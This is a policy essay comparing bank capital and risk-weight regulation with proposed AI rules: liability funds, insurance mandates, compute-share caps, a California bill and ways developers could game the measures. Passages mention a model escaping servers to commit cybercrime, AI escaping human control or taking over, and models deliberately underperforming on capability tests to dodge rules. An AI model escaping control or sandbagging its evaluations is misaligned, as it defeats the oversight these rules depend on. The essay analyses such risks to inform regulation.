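of that revenue each year. The cost of a reserve requirement takes the same form, so a developer with eager investors would experience Chatwell's rule as a small tax, even though he modelled it on bank capital.

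The rule would restrict a developer much more after an accident. Suppose a developer with $32.5 billion in revenue holds the required $6.5 billion in its fund and pays out $5 billion for the harm. The remaining $1.5 billion supports only $7.5 billion in revenue, so the developer has to refill the fund or give up more than three-quarters of its sales. Investors may be unwilling to provide the money. Banks face the same problem after heavy losses. A regulator would have to decide in advance how quickly the developer must rebuild its fund.

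### Developers with little or no revenue

Chatwell's formula bases the fund on revenue, so a start-up with no product would need no fund, however dangerous its experiments. But danger can arise before a company sells anything. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face break-in, seven months later, also began in a test.

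Developers that publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models, raise the same problem. If a company gives its model away, other businesses may earn the revenue from running it. Chatwell's alternative of charging business users would collect money from a bank that runs a free model, but not from a criminal who downloads it. The developer also can't withdraw the model after publishing it.

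Small companies that do have sales would have to hold very little money under the percentage rates. A firm with $50 million in revenue would have to hold $10 million at the 20 per cent rate. In the earlier example, that fund would make the precaution worth $50,000 a year more to the firm's owners, but the precaution would cost $200 million. A flat requirement of $20 billion would shut the firm down and remove most of the competition that large developers face.

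Trout suggests that the cover required of smaller developers could rise with their activity. This would make the cover affordable but still leave most of the losses from a disaster unpaid. For a small firm with a dangerous model, a regulator would do better to control what the firm may release than to rely on a fund.

### Harms that money can't repair

In its share filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

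Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give three reasons:

- Bank losses are all in money, but an agent can leak data, misdirect a payment and break a rule in one session, and no agreed exchange rate converts these harms into one another.
- A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss from any source, but safeguards aren't interchangeable. More human reviewers can't do the work of a system that reverses mistakes.
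- Later income can make good a financial loss, but nobody can recall stolen data once it has spread.

They conclude that irreversible harm requires prevention, for example by removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action. They also prove that, in their model, no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention. The proof assumes that human review can't stop an irreversible action, which makes the result less surprising. But a bank can require a person to approve every large payment before it is sent, which may well stop an irreversible mistake.

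The argument about money is also slightly overstated. Courts routinely award money for deaths and injuries, and a payment can support a family even though it can't undo the harm. But compensation would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to receive it, and a developer's owners would lose everything whether or not there was a fund.

Against a risk such as a model escaping control, the fund could help only through its yearly cost. Setting aside another $10 billion before training such a model would cost the developer $800 million a year, and it might decide against the project. The regulator could get the same effect from an $800 million tax, without implying that $10 billion would cover the damage. If the danger is serious enough, a ban makes more sense than either.

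Nagaraj and Lee's work raises a further problem for any shared fund. Pooling works when members' losses don't coincide, but a flaw in one model can affect thousands of businesses that rely on it. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. A mutual with five members could hardly spread such losses, so its value would have to come mainly from preventing them.

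### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurers have money at stake when a customer causes harm, so they may inspect the customer's systems and require precautions. But insurance weakens the customer's reasons to be careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage developers to reduce risk. They base this partly on cyber insurance, where companies' defences and attackers' methods change quickly.

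Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers could help, especially with rare catastrophes. Even if an insurer can't tell which developer is more careful, it can charge more as a developer's activity grows, which discourages excessive growth. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though he finished the research before joining it.

Nuclear power provides his best evidence. By the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Insurers inspected plants and helped train operators, but so did others, and strict public regulation makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance. Reactors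 also change slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. An insurer may therefore learn little about this year's models from last year's accidents.

Cyber insurance has a more worrying record. Trout acknowledges that some insurers' lawyers withheld investigation results from customers to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That lowers the cost of lawsuits but makes the next accident more likely. He recommends disclosure rules and clearer liability, since an insurer that can't dispute blame has more reason to prevent the harm.

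The effect of a mandate therefore depends heavily on its details. Trout expects little from a broad mandate that requires about $100 million of cover, allows many exclusions and lets companies insure themselves through their subsidiaries, known as captives. He would require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a highly rated insurer, and would ban captives that insure only their parent company.

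His objection to captives also applies to Chatwell's fund, because both leave the money with the developer and give no outsider a financial reason to inspect its work. Economic theory doesn't always favour insurance over a minimum level of assets. Trout reports that a minimum may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, rather than how bad. But a regulator who chose the fund would have to do the inspecting that an insurer might otherwise do, and would need enough experts to do it well.

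## Requiring AI developers to set aside part of their compute

A compute-share rule limits the share of compute an AI developer spends on research but not the total amount, so a developer that doubles its compute may also double its research. A strict version, such as a 5% cap, could still slow research a great deal, since each extra unit of research compute would require another 19 for other purposes, such as serving customers or safety research.

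That version comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explained how the government could start with American companies alone. They spent about a week on their proposals and call them tentative, so the method matters more than the exact percentages.

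### The 100-unit example

Lifland and colleagues would require AI developers to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside users and at least 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including experiments, training better models and running AI agents that do research inside the company.

| Use of compute | Required share | Developer with 100 units | Developer with 200 units |
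|---|---|---|---|
| Serving outside users | At least 70% | 70 | 140 |
| Published safety research | At least 25% | 25 | 50 |
| Everything else | What remains | 5 | 10 |

If the same developer would otherwise spend 60 units on research and training, the rule cuts that work to a twelfth of its size. Sixty is plausible for a company that invests heavily in research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. OpenAI has far more customers now, so the share it spends on research may be lower.

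The cut is large, but growth undoes it. If the developer quadruples its compute every year, it gets back to 60 units of research after

$$\frac{\ln 12}{\ln 4} \approx 1.8\ \text{years}.$$

Without the rule, the developer would have 720 by then. A fixed share therefore keeps its research compute 1.8 years behind where it would have been, as long as compute grows at that pace. Capabilities could be delayed longer, because running fewer experiments would probably also slow progress in training methods.

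### What one more unit of research costs

To gain 1 unit for research under these percentages, a developer has to obtain 20. It must use 14 of them to serve outside users and 5 for safety research. Suppose each unit costs 1, and each extra unit used to serve outsiders brings in $m$ of extra revenue. If the safety research earns nothing, the extra unit of research costs

$$1 + 5 + 14(1 - m) = 20 - 14m.$$

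Research costs 6 per unit instead of 1 if new users just cover the cost of their compute, and 13 if they cover half of it. A developer would already want to serve anyone who pays more than their compute costs, so it may have to cut prices or give more away to meet the minimum.

As with a bank's reserve requirement, the cost depends on what the set-aside portion earns, so a developer loses nothing on the 14 units if its customers pay for them in full. But while a central bank can supply reserves on demand, no equivalent institution supplies chips or customers.

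Capital is a closer match in that respect, since investors decide whether a bank gets more of it. But a bank must raise a different and more expensive kind of funding to lend, while a developer expands its allowance by buying more of the resource it already uses. If research is worth more than 6 per unit, the rule could even make the developer want more chips. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem* argues that electricity shortages probably won't hold back American data centres dramatically or permanently. Total compute could therefore keep growing for some time, though chip supply would still limit its pace.

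A developer can also spend its profits from serving customers on more compute, 5 per cent of which may go to research, much as a bank can use retained profit to support more loans. A start-up with no customers can't meet the 70 per cent minimum, so this rule would shut down its research unless the law exempted it. The start-up would have no obligations under Chatwell's fund.

### Waiting periods and pauses

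Lifland and colleagues offer the two minimums as one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring developers to spend all their compute on serving outside users. Another is a waiting period, under which companies could use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They would choose either the minimums or the waiting period as the main rule, though they think a safety minimum could accompany the waiting period. In the long run, they prefer a limit on the risk each company creates.

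A company can't shorten a waiting period by buying more chips. If it finishes a better model every three months, its researchers would always work with one that is three generations old. Outsiders could also use a new model and look for its faults before the company used it to build the next one. And the rule would do little to slow research if AI contributes little to it, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object.

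Readers of the AI Futures Project blog raised two problems with this option. Developers might accumulate increasingly capable models without learning from real use whether those models behave well. The end of training is also hard to define, because a company can keep adjusting a model for months. The law could restart the clock after every significant change, but then someone would have to decide which changes are significant.

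### The California bill

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a compute-share rule with a waiting period. State attorney general Rob Bonta is a sponsor. The bill follows the state's November report, which recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build more capable successors.

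According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that leading developers may devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. Developers would publish each month how much compute went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

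According to a second article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could impose the limits only after certain findings, such as that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict research, delay internal use of new models, or require developers to use a percentage of their compute to reduce risk.

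The two versions would have very different effects. A cap that applies from the start resembles the minimum capital ratio. A cap that applies only after a finding is closer to the countercyclical buffer, which a national authority can leave at zero until it sees a credit boom. Under the second version, the monthly reports might be the only effect developers notice for years. Neither article gives the size of the cap or the length of the wait. The legislature could change both, since the bill is still at an early stage.

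The quarterly review could correct the main weakness of a share rule. Suppose the cap starts at 10 per cent, and a developer with 100 units of compute quadruples its total every year. To hold the compute used for self-improvement at 10 units, the office would have to lower the cap to about 7 per cent after one quarter, 5 per cent after two and 2.5 per cent after a year. The rule would then effectively be a fixed limit on the amount. The office would also need political support to tighten the cap every quarter, despite objections from companies that could truthfully say they had done nothing new.

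A cap on self-improvement is harder to enforce than a minimum for outside users. Sales records show fairly well who used a model, but to enforce the cap, someone has to decide what counts as self-improvement. A researcher who asks a model to write the code for an experiment is, to some extent, using AI to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues face the same difficulty with their waiting period, and think auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice.

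Another California senator, Jerry McNerney, has introduced a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. This approach would not require setting a percentage, but it would still require defining the activity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still enforce its own limits if one passed in its present form.

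It is less clear whether the federal government could impose compute shares without a new law. Lifland and colleagues say the government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that no federal statute mentions how companies allocate compute, and estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The first reader seems right about the ordinary process, and emergency laws tend to leave out details such as a rule that changes every quarter.

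### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The best-known voluntary promise of this kind failed. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received close to the promised amount.

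Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute set aside would have shrunk as its total grew, because 20 per cent of the compute secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount. If a company had 100 units then and quadrupled its compute every year, 20 units would be 5 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after two. A law has to base the share on current compute and say whether that includes rented chips and subsidiaries' chips.

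Someone outside the company also has to be able to check that it complies. Lifland and colleagues would rely on auditors with extensive access to the company's systems, and cite the access that Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A reader objected on the AI Futures Project blog that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit might restrict its training. Another reader contrasted it with the legal right of access that bank examiners have. A compute-share rule probably needs to copy that right more than any other part of bank regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but a company may find it easier to refuse access to an auditor it hired than to an examiner with a legal right to it.

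### Safety research doesn't absorb losses

Compute a developer has spent on safety research can't cover the losses from an accident, the way a bank's capital covers losses on its loans. The research can only make accidents rarer or less harmful, and nobody knows by how much.

This makes it harder to justify a constant percentage. A bank that doubles both its loans and its capital can survive the same percentage loss as before. Suppose that doubling a developer's other research raises its yearly chance of a serious accident by half, while doubling its safety research lowers that chance by a fifth. If the developer doubles both, the chance becomes

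$$1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$$

times what it was, though the developer still obeys the same shares. With other numbers the risk could fall, and there is no good way yet to tell which case applies.

The 70 units for outside users don't absorb losses either. Reserving them keeps chips away from research, which helps against the danger Lifland and colleagues care most about, an AI system that permanently escapes human control. But it may increase other dangers, such as criminal use of existing models, because it requires companies to run those models on more chips for more people.

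Safety research has an advantage over Chatwell's fund because it might prevent harm that no payment could repair. But the quality of the research matters more for preventing such harm than its share of the compute, which is all a percentage rule measures.

### Relabelled work and useful by-products

A developer that has to set aside 25 units of compute for safety will be tempted to label other work as safety research. Even when developers label their work honestly, some of it has both safety and commercial value. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell.

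Lifland and colleagues try to avoid having auditors classify every project. They would require developers to publish the results of all work in the safety allocation, and the code too, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the company must spend the 25 units whether it runs a real safety project or a disguised attempt at a better product. Suppose a secret improvement would be worth 15 to the company, but only 3 if competitors can copy it, while an honest safety project is worth 1. Publication removes most of the temptation, but the company still prefers the improvement. Auditors would have to look for such cases, although published results would make the obvious ones easy to spot.

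Publication can also make safety research less useful. A company may study older models if publishing experiments on its newest ones would reveal how it built them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to be harmless even if all of it ended up advancing capabilities. They would adjust the exceptions until the work produced more safety than capability, and only then raise the minimum to 25 per cent. They suggest that auditors could instead check the research privately and estimate how much it would improve the company's own models.

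In their forecasts, they assume that the 25 units of safety research advance capabilities as much as 5 units of ordinary research, so the effective total is 10 units instead of 5. If half of the safety work advanced capabilities as much as ordinary research does, the total would be 17.5, and the rule would restrain research much less than the headline percentages suggest.

The minimum for outside users also has loopholes. Two developers could each pay to use the other's models for AI research, and both could count this as serving outside users. British banking groups seem to have done something similar when they moved loans from subsidiaries to branches. The law could refuse to count sales to other AI developers, but a company could still buy training data that a customer had produced with the company's own model.

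### Wasted compute, and slowing down at the wrong time

A quarter of a large developer's compute is a lot to set aside for safety research. For OpenAI, a quarter of its 1.7 million H100s is 425,000 chips, which would cost about $7.4 billion a year at $2 an hour. At first, there may not be enough good experiments, or enough people to design them, to use that much compute well, and some of the work would probably be done only to meet the requirement.

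Lifland and colleagues propose a gradual start, which partly answers this. Companies would test a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now, in part to work out the rules on publication. Waste also matters less to a regulator whose main aim is to slow research, since a chip running a pointless experiment isn't training a better model. But a regulator with that aim could instead raise the minimum for outside users, so that someone benefits from the chips.

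The rule could also take effect only when it is needed. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere only once a threshold is passed. The compute could go to running models and building applications, for example. Lifland and colleagues are confident that strong limits make sense around the time when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong limits are already worthwhile.

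A legislature could write the trigger into law, for example by requiring a company to reserve 25 per cent of its compute for safety once its best model reaches a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This would spare developers with weaker models, and it would cover capable models that better training methods keep below a compute threshold. But companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

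Their more serious criticism of their own rule is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer that time later, when each step is more dangerous and the models are good enough to help with safety research. A regulator could tighten the shares as capabilities rise, but the shares would still be the same for careful and careless companies.

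A limit on risk would, in principle. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues suggest an average of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, as an example of how to reduce the total risk from 75 per cent to about 40. Over 18 months, three companies at that limit would run a combined risk of

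$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%,$$

if the monthly risks are independent. Eighteen months is their example of how long the dangerous period would last at full speed. If slowing down stretched it to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow about 60 per cent, so the limit would have to fall as the period got longer.

These percentages are guesses, and companies would press assessors to lower them. Lifland and colleagues concede this, and add that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Required compute shares apply to every covered company in the same way, and violations are easier to prove.

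### Developers outside the rule

An American rule wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads in capabilities by four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn much from the outputs and methods of American models, so slower American progress would slow China too. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. These arguments make a temporary slowdown plausible, but the one-year estimate is a judgement by people who favour slowing down.

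Within the United States, the California bill would leave out the sixth-fastest lab. Foreign branches replaced about a third of the lending that British banks cut. Smaller AI developers might likewise hire the researchers and do the work that the five largest could not. But they would have trouble getting enough chips, because the large companies would have no reason to give theirs up and might even buy more.

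If Chinese developers came close to overtaking American ones, Lifland and colleagues would let American companies speed up again. The developer with 100 units could then go from using 5 units for research to using 60 almost overnight, because it would already own the chips and would only have to reassign them. They worry about such a jump at the end of an international agreement, but consider it less important for a domestic rule. It seems important there too, since a government that lifted the rule in response to Chinese progress would allow a twelvefold increase in research compute just when it felt least able to insist on caution.

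## Setting risk weights and preventing manipulation

Risk weights would let a regulator impose stricter obligations on dangerous AI work than on harmless work, which a uniform compute share can't do. But somebody has to judge how dangerous each activity is. When regulators let German banks estimate the risk of their own loans, the estimates were too low, and the error was largest where a low estimate reduced the bank's capital requirement most.

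### Fixed weights and banks' own estimates

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted bank assets into five classes with fixed weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. An unsecured loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore earn more on the same capital by lending to the riskier of two companies.

Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own models instead if their supervisor agreed. In the simpler model-based version, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulator supplies the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

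A formula turns these estimates into a weight. For a loan to a large company, with the regulator's standard inputs, a default probability of 0.5 per cent gives a weight of about 70 per cent. Lowering the estimate to 0.25 per cent reduces the weight to 49 per cent. The same quarter-point reduction from 2.5 per cent lowers the weight only from 122 to 119 per cent, so a bank gains most by lowering estimates that are already low.

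### Two estimates for one German firm

German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans on model-based weights and others on fixed weights. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans on model-based weights affected its capital requirement.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap. They had central-bank records of large loans by 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted models. Among those 45, they looked for pairs that lent to the same firm, where only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of defaulting in the next year.

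The estimates that counted were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced required capital for a typical firm by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

This comparison shows only that the banks disagreed, but the default records show which estimates were wrong. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated default rate for loans on model-based weights was 1.8 per cent, while the actual rate was between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent each year. For loans still on fixed weights, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent and the actual rate was between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent, so the banks were, if anything, too cautious. If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for the model-based loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

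The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their models implied, because they charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on them, compared with 7.9 per cent on the others. Behn and colleagues inferred these rates for a smaller sample because the credit register doesn't record them. Risk estimates were also lower at banks that had less capital or depended more on lending for their income.

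Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default risk for existing loans did not drop when a portfolio switched to model-based weights. Most of the underestimation came from new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before. The paper does not accuse the banks of fraud, but loan officers may have left out bad news that was hard to document.

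Banks could also have underestimated risk without anybody intending it. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the best terms, so banks tend to win the loans whose risk they underestimate. AI developers could have the same problem. A company whose tests happened to underestimate the risk of one product would need only a small buffer for it, and so would have a reason to expand that product fastest.

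Supervisors had approved every one of these models but didn't notice the problem, because many banks had more than 100 models and supervisors checked them one at a time. In a portfolio of 500 firms, each with an estimated default probability of 0.38 per cent, a supervisor should expect about two defaults a year. Even if the estimate was right, four or more defaults would happen about one year in eight, so a year with four defaults is weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

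### American banks on the same loan

Large American loans often have several lenders, and banks that used their own risk models, or were preparing to, had to tell regulators how risky they thought each loan was. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's default estimate for a loan was from the median estimate of the banks that reported on it. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above.

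Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was about 1 percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

A given bank's estimates also tended to be lower when its own capital was lower, and the link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where a bank has less room for judgement. These findings make deliberate understatement more plausible, though banks with little capital may simply be more relaxed about risk. The study has no default data, so it can't show whose estimates were right. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, which makes the median an unreliable benchmark, and some banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements.

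The two studies found understatement to be worst among different firms, the safest in Germany and the riskiest in the United States. Much of this apparent disagreement may come from the units. Behn and colleagues measured the gap as a percentage of the estimate, while Plosser and Santos measured it in percentage points. Taking 30 per cent off an estimate of 0.3 per cent removes only 0.09 percentage points, while taking 10 per cent off an estimate of 5 per cent removes 0.5 points.

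Some of the variation is probably honest disagreement. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found large differences between the estimates of nine big American banks, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Honest assessors of AI models would presumably disagree even more, because they have much less evidence.

### A floor under the models' results

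The main international response was Basel III's output floor, set at 72.5 per cent of the standard result. In an example from the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, the floor raises a bank's required capital by a third.

Once a bank is at the floor, a lower risk estimate no longer reduces its required capital. The bank also loses the capital reduction for choosing the safer of two borrowers with the same standard weight, and regulators allowed models in order to reward that choice.

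A bank above the floor can still gain from low estimates. The German model-based loans had an average weight of 49 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the loans on fixed weights. The ratio is about 80 per cent, which is above the 72.5 per cent floor. The comparison is rough, because the loans differed and the floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, but it suggests that the floor could have left much of the German understatement uncorrected.

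The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* phase the floor in from 50 per cent in 2023 to 72.5 per cent in 2028. Britain plans to start in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). American regulators want to go further, which the Basel rules allow. Under their March proposals, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would stop using their own models for credit risk, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains.

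### Compute, autonomy and reach

The July 2026 paper *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* contains a detailed scheme for AI. Mehta applies it to models that developers use inside their own companies. These models are often the most capable, and few laws cover them. "Macro-prudential" means that the scheme covers problems across the whole sector, such as a flaw that several companies' models share.

The main measure is effective compute-at-risk, a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

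$$E = C \times A \times R.$$

$C$ is the model's effective training compute. $A$ is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the sector. $R$ is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely used system. The result is in weighted FLOP.

Two other measures adjust the picture. The first counts hours of expert testing:

$$T = \sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours tester $i$ spent, $\iota_i$ is the tester's independence and $\alpha_i$ is how much access the tester had to the model. The second is a robustness score from 0 to 1, which measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long tasks.

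Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach.

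| Measure | Calculation | Result | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted testing hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 | Requires 1,000 |
| Robustness score | Results of a set of tests | 0.62 | Requires 0.75 |

The company's own team spent 1,200 hours testing the model, but those hours count as only 360 because the team isn't independent. An outside contractor's 400 hours count as 196. A government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because the institute had limited access.

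This scheme uses a set of precautions as the buffer, where bank rules use capital. The company would have to isolate the model from most of its network and stop it from writing to software that production systems use. The company couldn't add users or tools, and it would need an independent evaluation before the regulator reconsidered.

Mehta also proposes rules that go beyond individual models. He would designate companies as systemically important AI institutions if their failure or compromise would affect the rest of the sector, and hold them to stricter requirements, much as the largest banks face a capital surcharge. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities advance quickly, as indicated by growth in the designated companies' combined compute-at-risk, together with benchmark trends and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Officials would have to respond publicly to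 these indicators but could choose what to do.

A government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups. Reporting would be voluntary at first, because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests can require it.

Mehta expects companies to game the measures and borrows several defences from banking:

- Fixed tables would tell assessors how to choose the factors for autonomy and reach, so that any trained assessor would get the same answer.
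- Companies would publish their own figure beside the standard one.
- Outside auditors could check the factors, with penalties for serious misreporting.
- The basic requirement would depend on measurements over a period, so a temporary change on one date would gain little.

Mehta describes Basel's floor as a cap on the results of banks' models, but it is a minimum. The proposal itself uses the idea correctly.

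No part of the formula is based on accident data. Mehta assumes that the three factors multiply, so doubling a model's reach has the same effect on the result as doubling its compute. Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrations and the access weights as placeholders. The paper reports no experiments, but a planned test would compare responses to a series of simulated emergencies with and without the scheme.

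The worked example shows some problems. Mehta blames the company's partial disclosure for putting the model in the strictest tier. But if full disclosure had settled its autonomy at 0.70, the result would still have been 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the line. Settling its reach at 0.15 would have brought the result below the line. The company could also meet the testing requirement with another 1,373 hours from its own team, about nine months' work for one employee.

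A score based on compute has the same weakness as a compute threshold. If another developer built an equally capable model with a third of the compute, that model would score 2.1 × 10²⁵, far below the strictest tier. The word "effective" might allow for an adjustment, but the paper doesn't define one.

$A$ is measured relative to the most autonomous system, so if every developer's systems became twice as autonomous, each developer's value of $A$ would stay the same. A scheme meant to detect danger building up across the sector would then miss part of it, unless the benchmark trends showed the increase.

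### What to weight

A regulator first has to decide whether risk weights apply to models, uses or companies. A weight on a model is easy to assign before release, but the same model can be used to translate recipes or operate a power grid. A weight on each use is closer to the possible harm, but it requires the developer to know what its customers are doing, and it fails once the developer publishes the model. A weight on the whole company covers internal experiments and poor security, but the company gains little from making one product safer. Mehta combines the first two in the score and adds the company tier.

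The next choice is what determines the weight. Each option gives developers a different way to lower it without lowering the risk.

| Basis of the weight | Example of a high weight | Way to lower it without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model does well on a hacking test | Train the model to do badly on that test |
| Access | An agent can change live systems without approval | Divide the permissions among several agents that work together |
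| Safeguards | Nobody outside has tested the model's filters | Pay for many hours of easy testing |
| Incidents | The company had a serious accident last year | Report fewer events as accidents |

Access is probably the best starting point for setting risk weights, because an inspector can check permissions and logs without interpreting a test score. Capability gives earlier warning, since a model may be dangerous before anyone gives it much access. Incidents come too late to be the main basis, and a weight that rises after each report would discourage reporting. Developers also don't have to report every incident. For example, California law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

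Finally, someone has to do the measuring. The developer knows its systems best but gains most from a low weight. An auditor that the developer pays may worry about losing next year's contract. Government inspectors avoid both problems but need a lot of staff. When the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models from 2017, it carried out more than 200 on-site examinations with around 100 people, according to Behn and colleagues.

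### Moving five units between classes

In this invented example, a developer has $100 billion in yearly revenue, so one unit of activity is $1 billion. The regulator sorts the activity into three classes and requires a fund equal to 10 per cent of the weighted total.

| Activity | Weight | Units at first | Weighted | Units after relabelling | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
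| Agents that need a person's approval to act | 1 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Agents that act without approval | 3 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **72** | **100** | **62** |
| **Required fund at 10%** | | | **7.2** | | **6.2** |

To move the 5 units, the developer adds an approval button to some of its agents, and customers set it to accept everything. The risk stays the same, but the required fund falls by $1 billion, which saves the developer $80 million a year at the earlier cost of 8 per cent.

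If an auditor has a one in ten chance of catching this each year, the fine has to exceed $800 million to make it unprofitable. Plosser and Santos similarly argue that the expected punishment for misreporting must be larger than the cost of honesty. The banks they studied faced no specified penalty for a poor model.

A floor of 72.5 per cent, as in Basel, would hardly help. With its activity correctly labelled, the developer's total is 72, so the floor would be 52.2. If the developer relabelled all 10 units of its most dangerous activity, its total would be 52, and the floor would raise the required fund only from $5.2 billion to $5.22 billion. A 90 per cent floor would raise it to $6.48 billion. Either floor works only if someone other than the developer classifies the activity for the standard calculation. Otherwise, relabelling would lower the floor too.

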